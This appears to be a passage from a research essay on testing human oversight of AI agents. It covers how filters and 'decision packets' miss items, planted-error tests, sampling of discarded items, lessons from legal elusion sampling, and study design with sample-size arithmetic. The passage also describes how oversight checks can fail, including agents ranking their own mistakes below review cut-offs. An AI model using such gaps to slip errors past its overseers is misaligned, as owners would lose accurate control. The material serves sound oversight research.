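To count misses, testers have to know which items belonged on the list. The most thorough method is to have independent judges read everything. At 40 seconds per item, each judge would need about 11 hours to read the 1,000 items in the earlier filter example. The judges shouldn't include anyone who built the filter, and they shouldn't see which items it chose.

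Judges will disagree. The three people who labelled Pochampally's scenarios agreed unanimously on only about half of them. Testers can publish the level of agreement and recalculate the results using each judge's labels, to see whether the same interface does better each time. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) compared methods of searching documents and concluded that independent judgments of a proper random sample allow a fair comparison despite some human error.

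But whether an item needed the owner depends partly on what that owner cares about, which an outside judge may not know. Yan separates what the task requires from what the user prefers. For example, booking an airport ride that the user requested is necessary for the task, but the user may still want to be asked before the agent spends money. A test can score decisions against the task and, separately, against preferences the owner stated beforehand. Those preferences are also an imperfect standard, because even among participants who decided on every action themselves, outcomes matched their earlier answers only about 75% of the time.

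Using **planted items** takes less effort. The researcher adds errors with known answers and counts how many the filter shows and the owner stops. The researcher has to add them to the agent's output before filtering, because putting them straight into the packet would test only the owner.

Test results depend heavily on which errors are chosen. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A designer could make almost any interface look safe by choosing errors that are easy to catch, so it is better for someone else to choose them, preferably from mistakes that agents have made in similar work.

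A few planted errors also give only a rough estimate of a filter's miss rate. If the filter shows 18 of 20, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%.

### Checking a sample of what the filter discarded

Planted items can't reveal kinds of error nobody thought to plant. For those, testers have to look through real items that the filter removed.

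Filter A showed 50 of the 1,000 items and discarded 950, including four the owner needed. Suppose a tester checks 300 of the discarded items at random. The other 650 remain unread, and the chance that all four misses are among them is

(650 × 649 × 648 × 647) ÷ (950 × 949 × 948 × 947) ≈ 0.22.

The tester therefore finds no misses about 22% of the time, even though the filter has missed four items, a tenth of those that needed the owner. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, the tester would have to check 500 items. A tester who checks 300 and finds no misses can conclude with 95% confidence only that the full 950 contain no more than seven.

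Sampling works better if the tester checks more items where misses are likely. Suppose filter B lists everything on filter A's list plus the next 100 items, which include three of A's four misses. A tester who reads all 100 and a random 200 of the remaining 850 still reads 300 items, but is certain to find three misses and has a 24% chance of finding the fourth. To estimate the total number of misses, the tester must count each miss in the random sample as 4.25, because the sample covers only 200 of the 850 items.

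The random part is still necessary, because a confidently wrong agent can push its mistake far below the cut-off.

### The same problem in lawsuits

Lawyers have argued about this check for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents and people read only those near the top. The share of unread documents that are relevant is called *elusion*. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, explains that sampling only the unread documents is appealing because, when relevant documents are rare, a useful random sample of the whole collection takes much more reading.

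One widely cited sample size is 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes is enough to estimate elusion with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is large for filter A, because two percent of its 950 discarded items is 19, nearly half of the 40 that needed the owner. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes sellers and commentators for quoting such margins as if they also applied to *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

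The larger problem is that people can also reject relevant documents after reading them. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, another article from ACEDS, gives an invented example with five million documents:

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
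| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sample only the unread pile and trust the rest, they estimate recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a 24-person team worked with ranking software on 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids, Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR*. According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the software reported 100% recall because a sample of the discarded pile (an elusion sample) contained no relevant documents. An expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how anyone had classified the documents, put recall at 64%. The elusion sample couldn't detect relevant documents that the reviewers had read and rejected.

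An owner can make the same mistake by dismissing a row that deserved action. A decision packet therefore needs samples of the rows the owner accepted, the rows the owner refused, and the discarded items. The court order *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) sets out a procedure that would transfer well. It requires a party to mix 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that people marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that nobody read. An expert then judges them without knowing which group each came from, because an expert who knows that every item was discarded may expect to find nothing. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a court ordered the same procedure in April 2025 in a dispute over insulin prices.

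The *Broiler Chicken* order also says that recall alone doesn't settle whether a search was good enough. The lawyers have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or repeat what they already have. The same applies to the items a filter misses.

One statistical mistake that is easy to carry over from legal review is repeating a check until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that this favours stopping when a lucky sample makes the review look better than it is. Filter A would pass a "no misses in 300" test 22% of the time. If its designer made changes that didn't help and retested it on a fresh sample after each failure, it would have a 52% chance of passing within three attempts.

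The second mistake is building the answer into the test. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) set out to avoid this in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* when comparing software with manual review. A tester of packets would make this mistake by assuming that only the items the owner acted on needed the owner. The test could then never detect an item the filter wrongly left out, because the owner can't act on an item that never appeared.

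### A concrete study

A good study would compare three ways of presenting the same agent work:

- **Full output:** the owner gets the files, the agent's messages and the complete trace.
- **Unfiltered queue:** the software splits the output into items and shows all of them, one after another.
- **Packet:** a filter chooses the items and the owner gets them as a decision packet.

If the packet does better than the queue, either the filter or the page layout could be the cause. A fourth group that received the filtered items in a plain queue would separate their effects.

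Participants should be people who already use agents. Where possible, each brings a finished agent run on a project of their own, and the researchers work on a copy of it. Participants have half-remembered context and real preferences about their own projects, which an artificial task would lack. The review should happen a day or two after the run, so that participants have to recover context they have forgotten. Because their projects differ, each participant also reviews a common project, on which the researchers can compare error rates fairly.

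The common project might contain 120 items, six with planted errors. Reviewing them at 40 seconds each takes 80 minutes, which is long enough for attention to fall. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, performance was much worse after 50 prompts. Three of the errors should therefore come early and three late. Some should be false statements in a summary, a test that Hossain and colleagues recommend as the next step for their own interface. The main result is how many of the six bad proposals go ahead, whether because the filter hid them or because the owner accepted them. The study should also report how many sound proposals the owner refuses.

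The researchers then close the interface and ask each participant what will change, why, what the agent failed to check, and what it decided without asking. They compare the answers with the record, much as *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* compared programmers' descriptions with the code. A month later, they ask participants which decisions about their own projects they have reversed.

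It is safer to give each of the three presentations to different people than to have everyone try all three, because finding one error changes how people look for the next. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Having everyone try all three requires fewer people, since each person serves as their own comparison, but a study that does this should at least vary the order and hold back all results until the end.

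### How many people the study needs

Suppose the true rates of wrong approval are the ones Hossain and colleagues measured, 32.5% with the full log and 24.2% with the ledger, and a new study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of decisions needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758] ÷ (0.325 − 0.242)² ≈ 460.

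These must be decisions about bad requests, since nobody can wrongly approve a good one. Each interface in the original study had only 120 such decisions. Even if all of them had been independent, a study of that size would detect a real difference this large only about 30% of the time. Its uncertain result is therefore weak evidence for or against the ledger.

The decisions weren't independent, because each person made several. Someone who approves everything contributes six wrong approvals out of six, but this tells the researchers about one person's habit, not six separate events. If *m* is the number of relevant decisions per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (always the same), the required number grows by a factor of

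1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With six bad proposals per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so each condition needs 690 decisions from 115 people, and the three-condition study needs 345 people. With a ρ of 0.2, each condition needs 154 people. Collecting more decisions from each person compensates poorly for having fewer people. If five people each judged 92 bad proposals, their 460 decisions would be equivalent to only about 46 independent ones at a ρ of 0.1.

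Decisions about the same planted error are also similar, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Hossain and colleagues accounted for both kinds of similarity in their statistical model. Adding participants can't make up for a narrow set of errors, so different groups should receive different sets.

Most teams building an interface can't recruit 345 owners, but they can still test large changes. Replacing Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt with the ledger cut wrong approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%, and detecting a difference that large takes only about 36 independent decisions in each condition. A study with a dozen people can reveal confusing labels and missing evidence, but it usually can't show which of two good designs is safer.

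### DoubleAgents in real use

Even large experiments usually end before owners have used their own rules for long. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people have used for real work. It helps an organiser invite speakers to a seminar series by email. The organiser supplies the speakers' names, the dates and some old emails, and the software starts with six standing rules on things like when to stop chasing someone who doesn't reply. The agent proposes a plan for the day, highlights the rule behind it, and drafts the emails for the organiser to approve.

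When a reply raises something no rule covers, the agent asks the organiser, and the software turns the answer into a new rule. In the paper's worked example, a speaker wants to present over Zoom. The organiser types that Zoom is allowed, so the next such request needn't reach the organiser.

Ten people first tried the system on simulated speakers over two days. Their average rating of the effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also became more comfortable letting the agent send emails without approval, except for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant trusted the agent to flag any information it lacked and had begun to skim everything else.

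Skimming is safe only if the flags are reliable. On 100 constructed cases, the software's detector for situations the rules don't cover was right 93% of the time when it was given the current rules. But this figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms, and a person who skims will notice only the false alarms.

Two PhD students with experience of organising academic events then used the system to send real invitations. One planned two seminar series, the first over seven days in August 2025 with 10 invited speakers, and the second over 12 days in January and February 2026 with 11. The other student organised a workshop panel over four days in September 2025 and invited six people. Both students had rehearsed for at least two hours on simulated versions of the people they planned to invite, and they had to approve every action the agent took on live email.

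The seminar organiser kept adjusting the rules for how often the agent followed up, how formal it was and what tone it took. Rules from the rehearsals worked in predictable situations, but real replies also brought unexpected ones, and this organiser went back to the simulation because "real life is super complex." The workshop organiser could see the current status without searching the inbox, and valued being able to read and edit the rules.

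Long and colleagues say that the accumulated rules and templates reduced the organisers' review work. The software logged emails, schedule updates and rule changes, but the paper gives no figures for minutes spent, drafts edited or approvals without changes, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The cause is also unclear, because the drafts may have improved enough to need less checking, or the organisers may have become less careful. To find out which, someone else would have to check a sample of the approved emails.

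A test with two organisers can show that the system is usable and that rules need maintenance after rehearsal, but not how often the system would fail for other people. Without a comparison, it can't show whether the system works better than a spreadsheet and an ordinary inbox. The test is also unlikely to reveal rare mistakes. If the agent made a serious mistake in one of every 50 invitations, there would be a 58% chance of seeing none in these 27.

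### A three-month deployment

*Working Through Representation* (2026) followed seven experienced agent users for three months while they did their own work in MalleableSpace, a visual canvas where people and agents arrange notes, documents and web pages. The participants reported creating 43 canvases, the largest with 629 items.

One of them developed a way to handle unfinished decisions. After exploring two directions without choosing between them, this person wrote the question in a brightly coloured note and left it on the canvas. This person could later select the note with the relevant material and ask an agent to help think it through. Packets might benefit from something similar, since an owner who isn't ready to answer needs somewhere to keep the question and its context.

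However, MalleableSpace has no filter, and nobody counted good and bad decisions. The researchers also changed the system during the study, letting participants connect their own agents in week 4 and extending what those agents could do between weeks 7 and 9. Any difference between the first month and the last could therefore come from changes to the software or from the users' growing experience. The evidence consists of group discussions, interviews, chat messages and cases the participants chose to share, which may underrepresent failures.

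### What each kind of study can establish

Research on overseeing AI has tended towards two extremes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of it consists either of controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks or of conceptual argument. The main methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
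| Laboratory task | Whether one design leads to more errors than another, if researchers assign people at random and know the right answers | Whether owners behave the same way with their own work on a busy day |
| Interview | Why people check some things and skip others, and which problems the designers overlooked | How often errors happen, especially those people never noticed |
| Usage log | How often people approve, edit and reverse decisions, and how this changes over months | Whether an approval was right or whether anyone read the item |
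| Field trial | Whether the interface still works with real interruptions, colleagues and changing rules | What caused an improvement, unless there is a comparison |

Interviews miss lapses of attention that people don't notice themselves. In one of the 12 interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, a person said they noticed they hadn't been paying attention only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Someone whose AI had made a less obvious mistake would have had nothing to report.

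Combining methods is more useful than choosing one. For example, interviews could identify the mistakes owners worry about, and a laboratory study could test whether a packet helps them catch those mistakes. In a field trial, the same owners could then use the packet in some weeks and the plain queue in others, in random order. An independent judge could check a mixed sample of accepted, refused and discarded items each week. Even with a few owners, the trial would provide better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although rules learned in packet weeks would probably carry over into queue weeks.

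### Consent and planted errors

Planted errors pose little risk in a simulation. Yan's agent used no real accounts, and Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw. In an owner's real work, a planted error could delete a file or send a message if the safeguards failed.

The simplest protection is to plant errors only in a copy of the project. If a study has to use live work, the software should hold every answer and discard those about planted items before the agent acts. Researchers should still never plant anything that would do serious harm if these safeguards failed. A false claim about an unused draft page might be acceptable, but a false payment instruction wouldn't be.

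Participants need to know that a study may include errors, but telling them exactly when to expect one would spoil the test. Dissanayake and colleagues, whose study had ethics committee approval, truthfully told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. This left participants to decide how much more to check. In a longer trial, owners could agree at the start to a few test items appearing at unannounced times over several months. Owners may be more alert at first, so the later weeks are likely to be more representative.

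An owner's consent to a study doesn't cover the speakers who receive the agent's emails, so planted errors must never reach them. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study their manager supports. The researchers should also keep individual error rates from the employer. Otherwise, owners might refuse every doubtful proposal for fear of a bad performance review, which would skew the results.

Privacy limits what researchers can measure. In the MalleableSpace study, the researchers read only what participants chose to share. This protected unfinished ideas, but the researchers could not check the rest for mistakes. As a compromise, a colleague who already has access could check a sample of the material and tell the researchers only how many mistakes it contained.

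Yan ran the study without outside ethics review, having no access to a board, and says so in the paper. Participants gave informed consent and could leave by closing the page. Those protections may be adequate for an 11-minute simulation, but planting errors in someone's real work calls for independent review beforehand.

When the study ends, researchers also need to give the owner a list of every planted item and any rules the owner wrote in response, with a chance to withdraw those rules. For example, an owner who sees a planted request to delete customer records might respond with a new standing rule, which would continue to affect real work after the study.
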